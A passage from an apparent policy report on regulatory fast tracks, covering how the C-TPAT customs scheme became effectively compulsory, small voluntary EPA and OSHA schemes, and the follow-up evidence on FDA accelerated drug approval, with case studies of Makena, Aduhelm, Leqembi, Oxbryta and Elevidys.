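A cargo security scheme provides better evidence of compulsion. US customs officials set up the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Companies that meet its security standards, and let officials check that they do, can get fewer inspections or quicker processing at the border. Membership is free and legally voluntary. According to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the scheme had almost 11,000 participants in August 2025, and its members accounted for over 51% of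 US imports by value in the 2023 fiscal year.

*Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program* (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the scheme's members for the US Department of Homeland Security, which received 3,279 replies, a response rate of 33%. Among those who could make an estimate, 56% said they would lose at least a tenth of their business if they left the scheme. The figure was 62% for foreign manufacturers and 79% for cross-border trucking companies. A quarter of those asked were not sure, and firms may overestimate a loss they have never suffered. Still, the differences between groups fit the survey team's explanation that many importers require their trucking companies by contract to be members.

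The Maritime Executive's *C-TPAT* (2008), by the customs specialist Karin Muller, describes how this happened. Large importers, typically retailers, joined first because they wanted seasonal goods to clear customs quickly. They had to get their suppliers, carriers and brokers to show how they met the scheme's security standards. Many went further and chose only suppliers that had joined or had an equivalent programme. Small suppliers then had to comply or risk losing their biggest customers. Muller writes that customs officials wanted this result, since a large customer has more power over its suppliers than a regulator does.

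The official reward seems too small to explain the uptake. Expeditors' *CBP Publishes CTPAT 2024 Annual Report* puts members' savings on cargo inspections at $47.3 million in a year. Importers, who benefit directly from fewer inspections, make up about 30% of members, so the saving comes to roughly $14,000 per importer. FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI* reported an early University of Virginia survey, which found that importers in the scheme spent about $54,000 a year on supply-chain security, compared with about $25,000 before they joined.

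That comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and the savings leave out the value of faster delivery. In 2017 GAO found that the customs agency's data were too unreliable to show how much members benefited. But a trucking company that would lose its main customer if it stayed out has a strong reason to join, even if its trucks never cross the border faster.

The pressure to join came mostly from customers rather than from a rival's earlier launch, and it grew as more customers joined. This resembles the version of the game in which falling behind hurts a company more than getting ahead helps it. The first members needed a reason of their own to join, but later ones joined mainly to avoid being left out.

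Wide membership has not guaranteed close oversight. GAO found that about 480 members had been involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents, mostly smuggling and similar offences, over five fiscal years. Members handle half of all imports and accounted for only about 1% of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, but the records left out incidents that members reported themselves. Customs officers also inspect members less often, so they will catch fewer of their offences.

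The agency was also inconsistent in how it handled the incidents it knew about. It took no action against one member after an incident in 2021, and suspended that member only two years later, after dozens more. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that officials carried out only 35 of the required post-incident analyses in five years, covering less than 2% of the incidents involving members. In July 2025 the scheme had 157 staff, or about one for every 70 participants, and its budget had not risen since 2020. A regulator whose fast track becomes compulsory could easily end up in the same position, with many more firms to oversee but no additional staff.

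### Schemes that stayed small

Performance Track, the EPA scheme that Coglianese and Nash studied, offered polluting facilities something similar. Members had to obey existing rules and make progress towards environmental goals that they set for themselves. In return, the EPA praised them in public, gave them low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some paperwork. The scheme began in 2000 and had 547 members when it closed in 2009. About 700,000 US facilities needed environmental permits, so it had attracted less than 0.1% of them. Even that figure overstates its uptake, since half the members didn't need a permit and 37 of them belonged to the US Postal Service.

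Competition seems to have had little to do with whether facilities joined Performance Track. Coglianese and Nash asked facility managers how much various groups influenced their environmental decisions. Both applicants and non-applicants rated the influence of competitors at about 2.5, the lowest or almost the lowest score in the survey, and that of government agencies at more than 4. A factory could ignore the program because joining did not help a rival reach customers any sooner.

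Customers did not push firms to join either, though they did with C-TPAT. Managers rated customers' importance at about 3.7 or 3.8 whether or not their firms had applied, so customers mattered to both groups about equally. About a quarter of the founding members did not renew when their first term ended, and they could hardly have left if they had needed membership to stay in business.

The Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the model for Performance Track, exempt workplaces with approved safety systems from routine inspections. Around 2013, after three decades, the programs had about 2,300 worksites, or 0.03% of the more than eight million in the country. By then 979 worksites had left voluntarily, while OSHA had asked only 22 to leave.

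Coglianese and Nash found that the EPA's voluntary schemes with bigger rewards attracted fewer members, a pattern they call the participation paradox. In the 33/50 Program, a company only had to send a letter promising to cut its releases of certain toxic chemicals, and nearly 1,300 companies took part. Project XL offered to waive almost any environmental rule for firms that could show better results another way, but it attracted only about 50 participants. Intel's Project XL agreement took 100 meetings of four to six hours each.

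They attribute the pattern to the criticism officials face if they give a valuable exemption to a company that turns out not to deserve it. An agency therefore makes entry harder whenever it raises the reward. When the EPA proposed more benefits for Performance Track members in 2005, environmental groups objected that its entry standards were too weak. The agency settled for modest changes, such as letting some members inspect their hazardous waste tanks once a month instead of every day or week.

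In the two-firm game, this means that the value of a lead and the burden of oversight tend to rise together. A regulator cannot assume that many firms will join a fast track with generous benefits, because the politics of offering those benefits may also make it burdensome to enter. The evidence for the paradox is fairly weak, though, because it rests on a rough three-point scoring of 29 schemes, and Coglianese and Nash acknowledge that they could not control for other influences, including how many facilities were eligible for each scheme.

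C-TPAT also attracted thousands of members, even though it required security checks. It had two advantages over the EPA's schemes. It promised to save time on every shipment, and its members passed the requirement on to the firms they did business with.

Small membership also left Performance Track politically vulnerable. The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* (2014) reports that members of Congress questioned its cost and that the Inspector General concluded the program had not shown that it met its goals. A new EPA head ended it abruptly in 2009. A fast track that few firms use may not last long enough to produce the evidence it was meant to produce.

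### What keeps the option open

Customers could stop a fast track from becoming a mandate by insisting on full review, and insurers could do so by refusing to cover a hospital that uses a product without it. In the original game, where oversight costs 2 units, suppose that half the customers will buy only fully reviewed products. A lead is then worth 3 units and lagging costs 2.5, so both firms still take the fast track. If three-quarters of customers insist on full review, the figures fall to 1.5 and 1.25, and neither firm takes it. Cautious buyers may therefore need to be a large majority to protect a firm that prefers full review.

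The regulator can get the same effect by limiting how many customers a fast-track product may serve at first. If each product can reach only a quarter of the market until its maker has delivered some evidence, a firm on the standard track loses much less by waiting. Staged authorisation, which is meant to limit harm, would also reduce this loss.

Capping the number of firms on the fast track works less well. If there is only one place, the firm that gets it earns 14 units and the other earns 5, which is less than the 8 it would earn if both could join. The firm left out can't be forced into deep oversight, but it bears the full disadvantage of being late. Firms would probably compete hard for the place.

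Small rewards also keep schemes optional, as Performance Track shows. A company would rarely lose customers to a rival that reached the market a few weeks earlier, but companies might not accept much oversight in exchange for so short a lead.

Going first can also be a disadvantage. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of device waited longer than the companies that followed it, probably in part because regulators have to work out what evidence to ask for. The first firm on a new fast track could face a similar delay while the regulator decides what counts as an incident and how to measure performance.

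Suppose going first costs an extra 5 units in the game. The leader would earn 9, less than the 10 it would earn if both firms waited, so neither would want to start. But if one firm started anyway, the other could follow at the ordinary cost and earn 8 instead of 5. First-mover costs may therefore delay a de facto mandate without preventing it. A regulator that paid one firm to go first, or published detailed guidance, could set off a rush it had not planned for.

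### Whether a de facto mandate is a good thing

Supporters of a de facto mandate can point out that it brings oversight to firms that no law required to accept it. C-TPAT reached foreign manufacturers and trucking companies through their customers' contracts, and a government might have struggled to regulate many of them directly. A voluntary scheme can also start sooner than a law and change more easily as officials learn.

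If everyone used the fast track, doubtful products would also no longer be concentrated there. In the earlier worked example, the break-even time for removing a bad product would then rise from 14.4 months back to 20.4.

But all those products would then skip full review, including ones whose makers had been willing to go through it. Hospitals that wanted a fully reviewed product might be unable to buy one. The regulator could also lose the reviewers and expertise it would need if the fast track failed, because few agencies keep staff for a route nobody uses.

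So far, competition has not made either of the large schemes, C-TPAT and the FDA's accelerated approval, compulsory. Importers outside C-TPAT still bring in almost half of US imports by value, subject to ordinary inspection. In 2025, 35 of the 46 new drugs reached the US market without accelerated approval. The standard track probably survives more because the FDA limits who may use accelerated approval, including by requiring an advantage over existing treatments, than because drug makers prefer it. If a fast track were open to every product in a market, no such limits would protect the standard track.

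A de facto mandate can also give firms less protection than a law would. Gina and colleagues report that C-TPAT's voluntary status has made it flexible, but has also made officials less consistent in applying its standards. The trade blog Security Debrief says losing membership does a company serious harm, because many members form significant business relationships only with other members. It also mentions anecdotal reports that officials were not yet suspending members consistently or openly. A regulator that can badly damage a company by removing it from a "voluntary" scheme should have to give reasons and hear an appeal, just as it would if membership were compulsory.

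Oversight is likely to burden small firms most, because much of its cost does not depend on a firm's size. A firm a fifth as large as the others in the game would earn 2 units on the standard track and lose 1 by lagging. If oversight still costs 2 units, the small firm would lose all its profit by joining and half by staying out, while a large firm would lose only a fifth by joining.

There is little direct evidence on small firms. A survey by Trade Bridge International, an association for small and medium-sized traders, found that about 55% of firms with fewer than 500 employees could not tell what they would gain from C-TPAT. But the association got just over 100 replies from about 8,000 emails, according to FreightWaves' *Small firms fail to see benefits of joining C-TPAT*. In the much larger survey by Gina and colleagues, 51% of C-TPAT members thought the benefits outweighed the costs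 and another 29% thought they were about equal. But it covered only members, so it missed any firm that had lost its customers because it could not afford to join.

A regulator could ease the burden by charging for oversight in proportion to sales. The small firm would then pay 0.4 units instead of 2, and would join and keep 1.6. But a small company's product needs as much evidence as a large one's. A study of the hypothetical mammogram reader's accuracy would still need about 200 cancers, however few hospitals had bought it, so larger firms or taxpayers would have to pay for part of the study.

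## Accelerated drug approval: what the follow-up studies found

Accelerated approval is optional for drug makers, but the FDA granted it 344 times between 1992 and 2024, often enough to show whether later evidence makes up for what a regulator gives up at the start. Researchers have checked how many of the promised trials took place and what those trials found.

### From AIDS drugs to cancer drugs

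The pathway grew out of the AIDS crisis, when people with HIV could not wait for conventional trials to finish. The FDA's 1992 rules let it approve drugs on surrogate endpoints and withdraw approval if the maker did not complete the confirmatory trials with due diligence (Johnson, Ning and colleagues, 2011, *Accelerated approval of oncology products*). Infectious diseases accounted for 65% of the approvals in the first ten years (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance*). Between 2012 and 2021, 83% were for cancer.

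For cancer drugs, the usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. In an FDA review, *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval*, Beaver, Howie and colleagues (2018) found that 81 of 93 cancer approvals relied on it. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so a company can measure the response rate without a comparison group. In 67 of the 93 cases, the evidence came from single-arm trials, in which every patient takes the new drug.

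Single-arm trials are quick, but they cannot show whether a drug prolongs life, because they have no comparison group of patients who did not receive it. A high response rate, which is used as a surrogate for survival, cannot show this either, since a tumour may shrink and then grow back. Most analyses comparing results across cancer trials have found only a weak link between surrogates and survival, as Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) note in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*.

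### How many approvals held up

Researchers count *indications*, or approved uses, because one drug may treat several diseases. In the newest count, Du and colleagues followed all 161 cancer indications that the FDA had approved on single-arm trials by August 2025. By then 71 had converted to regular approval, meaning the FDA considered their benefit confirmed. Another 23 had been removed from the label, and 67 were still awaiting a decision, including 18 that had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials.

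Sixteen of the 23 withdrawals followed a trial that missed its goal. Makers could not recruit enough patients in two cases and failed to supply the required data in three, and the last two involved safety concerns. The withdrawn drugs had a median response rate of 24% in their original trials, against 38% for those converted to regular approval, so the surrogate was somewhat informative. But almost a third of the converted drugs had response rates below 30%, so a stricter cut-off would have kept out many drugs that the FDA later confirmed.

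*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed a smaller group for longer. It covered 46 cancer indications granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. By mid-2023, 29 of them (63%) had converted to regular approval, but the drugs had been shown to lengthen patients' lives or improve their quality of life in only 20 (43%).

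Two other counts cover more approvals. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* includes every cancer indication from 1992 to 2022. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the pathway, covers all diseases.

| Study | Approvals covered | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending | Withdrawn, as a share of decided cases |
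|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver and colleagues | 93 for cancer, to May 2017 | 51 | 5 | 37 | 9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 26% |
| *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* | 167 for cancer, 1992–2022 | 102 | 31 | 34 | 23% |
| Du and colleagues | 161 for cancer on single-arm trials, to August 2025 | 71 | 23 | 67 | 24% |
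| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 for all diseases, 1992–2024 | 189 | 45 | 110 | 19% |

These studies cover many of the same approvals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Beaver and colleagues concluded that only a small portion of indications fail to verify a benefit, but 37 of their 93 cases were still open. Failed drugs tend to take longer to leave the market than successful ones take to convert to regular approval (medians of 3.8 and 3.1 years in the 1992–2022 cohort), so an early count will find too few failures. The later drugs may also have been weaker.

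The share of decided cases that ended in withdrawal is close to the one in five assumed in the earlier example, but 3.8 years is more than twice that example's break-even time of 20.4 months. The comparison is rough because a cancer drug that merely fails to prolong life probably does much less harm than the bad product in the example.

### Converting without longer or better life

A drug can convert to regular approval without any evidence that patients live longer or feel better. Nine of the 29 conversions in the study by Liu and colleagues lacked such evidence, according to the trade news service RAPS.

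This usually happens because the confirmatory trial measures another surrogate, such as *progression-free survival*, the time until a patient's cancer grows measurably or the patient dies. Suppose patients on the standard treatment go six months before their tumours grow and patients on a new drug go nine, but both groups live 20 months. The new drug has improved progression-free survival, and the FDA may accept that as a clinical benefit.

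The FDA often doesn't require confirmatory trials to measure overall survival, the time until death from any cause. Du and colleagues found that it had specified this endpoint for only 39 of the 161 indications. It specified progression-free survival for 45 and response rate for 31, and it named no endpoint for 42. Among 69 conversions to regular approval with data, 15 relied on single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. Eleven of these used fuller results from the original trial, and four used a new trial.

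*Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials that supported conversions of drugs approved between 1992 and 2021. At the time of conversion, 25 trials had shown longer survival and nine better quality of life. The other 52 conversions relied on surrogates.

There are good reasons not to require evidence of longer survival in every case. In slow-growing cancers, a survival trial can take many years. Patients in the comparison group may also switch to the new drug once their own treatment fails, which can hide its effect on survival. Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, recommends emphasizing survival in highly lethal cancers and quality of life where later treatments can obscure a drug's effect on survival, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*.

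But if progression-free survival reliably predicted longer life, survival gains should eventually appear. Over a median of five years after conversion, Tibau and colleagues found them for only seven of the 52 remaining indications, and found quality-of-life gains for four more. Patients switching treatments may still hide some real benefits, but these results make it hard to assume that most of the drugs prolong life.

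The choice of endpoint also explains much of the disagreement about the pathway. Beaver and colleagues counted a verified benefit for 51 of their 93 indications. MedCity News' *Only one-fifth of cancer drugs with accelerated approval have prolonged survival* reported that Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim (2019) found longer survival for only 19 of 93. Tibau and colleagues also used a broader measure, a European scale of clinical benefit, and found a substantial benefit at conversion in 34 of the 73 trials they could score, a share between the other two.

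Some cancer drugs receive regular approval on evidence no stronger than that behind accelerated approvals. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025. In recent years, most approvals based on surrogate endpoints were regular from the start, so the makers did not owe the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires. Regular approval is therefore not always stricter, and a company that uses accelerated approval may owe a trial that a rival with similar evidence does not.

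### Failed trials and late ones

When a confirmatory trial fails, the drug does not automatically lose its approval. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) identified 18 cancer indications whose trials had failed or never finished. By July 2021, makers had voluntarily withdrawn 11, and the FDA had revoked one over the maker's objection. The other six were still on the label, four with accelerated approval and two with regular approval after conversion.

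One of the two was bevacizumab for glioblastoma, a highly lethal brain cancer. Its trial found no improvement in survival or quality of life, but the drug delayed tumour growth, and the FDA accepted that. The other was nivolumab for melanoma. The FDA converted its approval because other trials of the drug had succeeded.

A failed trial can leave doubt about whether a drug works for its approved use, since the trial may have tested slightly different patients. In April 2021 the FDA's cancer advisers reviewed six indications with failed trials and voted to keep four until another trial was complete. When a drug did lose an indication, the withdrawal came a median of 1.6 years after the bad results. An influential set of US treatment guidelines also continued to recommend several of these drugs, in some cases after the approval had ended.

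Many patients can take such drugs before the results arrive. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) covers five indications that later lost their approval. According to RAPS, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of these drugs instead of standard care while the drugs were available.

When confirmatory trials run late, it takes longer to learn whether a drug works. A 2022 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021 had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. According to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials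 lag*, they were about 20 months late on average, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

The 35 late cases involved 18 drugs. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes respectively, spent more than $18 billion on these unconfirmed drugs between 2018 and 2021. Some of the drugs may turn out to work, so the amount wasted could be much smaller.

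Follow-up studies can be delayed even when the company is willing to do them. BioPharma Dive listed changes in standard treatment and in a drug's ownership among the main causes of delay. A trial can become obsolete if its comparison treatment goes out of date. For rare diseases, too few patients may be left to recruit once the drug is on sale.

Ordinary approvals have similar problems. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported that many studies the FDA orders after approval are behind schedule or overdue. The maker of one drug, Tavneos, had enrolled only 21 of the 300 patients planned for its study about four years after approval.

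The inspector general also examined how the FDA grants accelerated approval. In HHS OIG's 2025 review of 24 approvals, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, three caused concern: Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease, Exondys for a muscle-wasting disease and Makena for preterm birth. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*. The inspector general chose 14 of the 24 drugs at random and the other ten because of existing concerns (AJMC, 2025), so the review does not give a failure rate for the whole pathway.

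### Safety problems after approval

Early trials are usually too small to reveal a drug's rarer harms. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021) covers 32 accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018. The trials before approval had a median of 164 patients, and the confirmatory trials had a median of 520. A trial of 164 patients can miss an injury that affects almost 2 in 100 patients.

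*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, tracking them until April 2025. The FDA later took at least one safety action on 36 of them, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Most of these actions added a warning to the label. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and two left the market for safety reasons.

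Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with regular approval. They cite earlier work, including a 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, which found more safety actions among drugs from expedited pathways than among others. That is a reason for concern, but the number of safety actions depends partly on how thoroughly anyone looks for harms. Of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory requirement included a safety analysis, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 drugs whose requirement did not include one. The FDA may have asked for more analysis of drugs that already looked riskier, or the extra analysis may have found harms that would otherwise have been missed.

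### What patients gained from earlier access

Defenders of the pathway can point to drugs that reached patients years earlier and saved lives, such as imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. In the FDA's review, the median time from accelerated approval to a confirmed benefit was 3.4 years. The gain may be larger outside cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 indications from 1992 to 2018 and puts the time saved at about 4.5 years. Three-quarters of those indications converted to regular approval, although one in five confirmatory trials failed.

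*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the years of life gained. The study took 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020 and used insurance claims to estimate how many Medicare patients took each drug before it won regular approval or left the market. It then applied survival results from clinical trials to those patients and modeled their survival until the end of 2022.

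About 179,000 patients got early access and gained some 76,000 years of life in total, an average of about five months each. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. In the model, 41 of the 90 indications produced no gain and four produced a loss. More than 31,000 breast cancer patients gained 1,648 years in total, an average of less than three weeks each.

Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. A common US benchmark for good value is $100,000 to $150,000 for a year in good health. Melanoma drugs were far below it, at about $26,000 per year of life gained, while breast cancer drugs cost $4.5 million. The share of early-access patients whose drug later lost its approval grew to about a quarter in 2020.

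These estimates could be too high, because Naci and colleagues counted survival gains even when they were too small to rule out chance, and left out side effects. They could also be too low, because the researchers assumed no gain where a drug had no survival data, ignored any improvement in quality of life, and stopped counting in 2022, when some patients were still alive because of the drugs.

An industry-sponsored study estimated that early access gained 263,000 years of life across the United States. It covered patients of all ages, which partly explains why its estimate is higher. According to Naci and colleagues, it also excluded 47% of eligible indications and based some of its survival benefits on non-randomised studies. But even the lower estimate is a large benefit, and a regulator that waited for survival data on every drug would have given up most of it.

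Supporters also say the pathway is removing failed drugs faster. According to Friends of Cancer Research, the median times to conversion and to withdrawal have fallen, and 87 of the 110 pending approvals were less than five years old. HHS OIG found that half of all withdrawals up to 2022 had happened since January 2021.

The size of the improvement is harder to establish. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. But some of that fall was inevitable, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by mid-2023. The study also included only ten withdrawals. Over the same period, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to at least three.

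FDA reviewers called the time a drug spends on the market before its benefit is confirmed an "accepted tradeoff", AJMC's *Expedited Approval Is Successful for Cancer Therapies, FDA Says* reported. Patients seem less united. In the interviews behind *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, many said faster approval could be right in some circumstances but was not always better. Some thought the FDA too slow and others too quick. The patients consistently named survival and quality of life as the outcomes that mattered most, but many confirmatory trials fail to show improvement in these outcomes.

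### The missing comparison

These studies can show how many promises firms kept and how many drugs failed. None of them compares accelerated approval with holding the same drugs back until the final results were in, so they cannot show directly whether patients would have done better under full premarket review.

Comparing accelerated approvals with regular ones does not isolate the pathway's effect, because the FDA reserves the pathway for serious diseases with few good treatments. Patients with those diseases may be sicker, and their drugs may be more toxic, however the drugs are approved. The studies also cannot count the drugs that would not exist without the pathway, those from small companies that could not have afforded to wait several more years for their first sales.

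Naci and colleagues had to assume that, without accelerated approval, each successful drug would have arrived on the day it actually converted to regular approval. It might have arrived sooner, because patients who could get a promising drug only by joining a trial would have had more reason to enrol, and a company that could not yet sell the drug would have had more reason to finish the trial. If so, early access saved less time and added fewer years of life than Naci and colleagues estimated.

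China's later approvals come close to a natural experiment on the effect of waiting. Du and colleagues identified 38 cancer indications that received early approval based on single-arm trials in both countries, and China approved them three years later on average. But patients and hospitals also differ between the two countries, so a simple comparison of survival would not isolate the effect of the delay.

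The model used by Naci and colleagues allows a narrower comparison between the pathway as it ran and one with a shorter wait for results. When they limited early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell from about $263,000 to $179,000. This is probably partly because the less useful drugs often waited longer for a decision. Breast cancer drugs with no survival benefit took an average of 36 months to convert to regular approval or leave the market, compared with 16 months for those that prolonged life.

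## Drugs that failed after early approval, and how the law changed

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, kept its US approval for about four years after a large trial found no benefit. The maker had delivered the promised evidence, but the FDA struggled to act on it.

### Makena: a slow removal

The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval on 3 February 2011. In a trial, fewer women on the drug than on a placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that their babies were healthier, but the agency judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies.

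The confirmatory trial included 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first. Its 2019 results showed no benefit to newborns and no effect on early births, so they did not confirm the first trial's finding. FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) argued that the agency's drug centre would not have approved Makena if it had seen both trials at the start.

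The drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval on 5 October 2020. The maker asked for a hearing nine days later, but the agency took ten months to grant one and another fourteen to hold it. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes a year of preparation that included disputes over documents. The approval ended on 6 April 2023, 146 months after it began and 30 months after the drug centre proposed withdrawing it.

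By the time of the hearing, even Makena's maker, Covis, accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit. It wanted to keep selling the drug to women at higher risk while it ran a third trial, and argued that women would join more readily if the drug stayed on the market. FDA staff expected the opposite. The committee's patient representative said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial. Another adviser, however, worried that women would distrust a drug that the FDA had removed. According to FDA slides shown at the hearing, a new trial would probably take at least another ten years. The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale in the meantime.

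The hearing also showed why the burden of proof matters. Thirteen of the 15 voting advisers said the evidence did not show that Makena worked. But some of them added that it did not show that the drug was ineffective either, and one adviser abstained for that reason. The law allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug that was no longer shown to be effective. If it had required the agency to prove that Makena was ineffective, the FDA might have lost. But the law said that the FDA "may" withdraw the drug, not that it must, and Covis kept its approval while the dispute lasted.

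### Aduhelm and Leqembi: the same surrogate, two different waits

In 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm when success looked unlikely. A later analysis suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's outside advisers found this unconvincing. In June 2021, the agency instead granted the drug accelerated approval because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains.

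Scientists disagreed about whether clearing amyloid helps patients, and the FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to find out. In 2022 Medicare limited coverage of Aduhelm to patients in clinical trials, which left the drug with almost no market. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was giving up the drug. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*, the confirmatory trial had about 1,000 patients at more than 200 sites when Biogen began shutting it down. The approval was due to end in November 2024, 41 months after it began, and the trial would never show whether the drug helped patients.

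Leqembi, which Biogen sells with the Japanese company Eisai, also clears amyloid. It received accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval that July, after a confirmatory trial of about 1,800 people succeeded. Over 18 months, patients on Leqembi declined 27% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Some doctors think patients would not notice a difference that small.

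Leqembi's success suggests that amyloid had some value as a surrogate, though it does not show that Aduhelm worked. Both drugs received early approval on similar evidence, but Leqembi's confirmatory trial had already finished when the FDA approved it. Patients and doctors therefore waited six months to learn whether Leqembi worked, compared with up to nine years for Aduhelm.

### Oxbryta: harm that looked like the disease

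The FDA approved Oxbryta in November 2019 for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. The drug raised patients' haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the agency expected this to reduce complications.

Later trials raised doubts about Oxbryta's safety. In one trial in children, eight patients taking Oxbryta died, compared with two taking a placebo, according to the European Medicines Agency, which began a safety review in July 2024. Pfizer, which had bought the drug's developer, withdrew Oxbryta worldwide on 25 September 2024, 58 months after the US approval. The company said the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

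The removal was quick because the company did not contest the evidence. A comparison group revealed the problem, which doctors' reports alone would probably not have exposed. Sickle cell disease itself causes painful crises and early deaths, so a doctor whose patient died on Oxbryta would have had little reason to suspect the drug.

### Elevidys: deaths and a disputed halt

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Because patients receive it only once, they cannot stop treatment if something goes wrong, and withdrawing it from the market protects only those who have not yet received it.

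Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could walk, because it made their muscles produce a shortened version of a missing protein. That October its confirmatory trial missed its main goal. On 20 June 2024 the FDA nevertheless widened the approval to everyone aged four and over who could walk, as Citeline's *Sarepta Obtains Broader DMD Label For Elevidys* reported. The agency made that approval a regular one and granted a new accelerated approval for patients who could not walk.

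In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. The maker, Sarepta, paused shipments for such patients after the second case, according to the patient group PPMD (2025). In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. A week after that, the FDA let it resume supplying patients who could walk.

In November 2025 the FDA limited the label to patients who can walk, 17 months after extending it to those who cannot, and required a boxed warning about liver failure (AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025)). It also ordered another study of liver injury. Sarepta plans to test whether an extra immune-suppressing drug reduces the risk, which might let it treat patients who cannot walk again.

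In January 2026, Elevidys was still approved for patients who can walk, and Sarepta's *Community Letter* (2026) presented three-year results as proof that the therapy changes the course of the disease. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because the boys on placebo received Elevidys after the first year. A three-year comparison therefore has to use untreated patients from outside the trial, who may differ in other ways.

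### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA can now set conditions for the confirmatory trial, including enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date. It can also require the trial to be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards (FDA Law Blog, *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough*, 2025).

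The FDA's draft guidance sets a fairly demanding standard for when a confirmatory trial counts as "under way". According to Law360's *Takeaways From FDA's Updated Confirmatory Trial Guidance*, the agency wants full enrolment before approval when recruiting patients afterwards would be particularly hard. It can still make exceptions. Experts at a National Academies meeting said the FDA should explain these publicly (Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*).

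This law also created the 180-day progress reports and requires the FDA to publish the information promptly. Doctors, investors and rival companies can then notice a stalled trial even if the agency does nothing.

FDORA also made it an offence not to carry out a required trial with due diligence, which should have let the FDA fine companies. But the Supreme Court later limited agencies' power to impose fines without going to court, and this sanction is now largely neutralised, according to AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement*. The FDA's main remaining threat is to withdraw the drug, which is hard to do when a company is slow to run its trial but the drug may well work.

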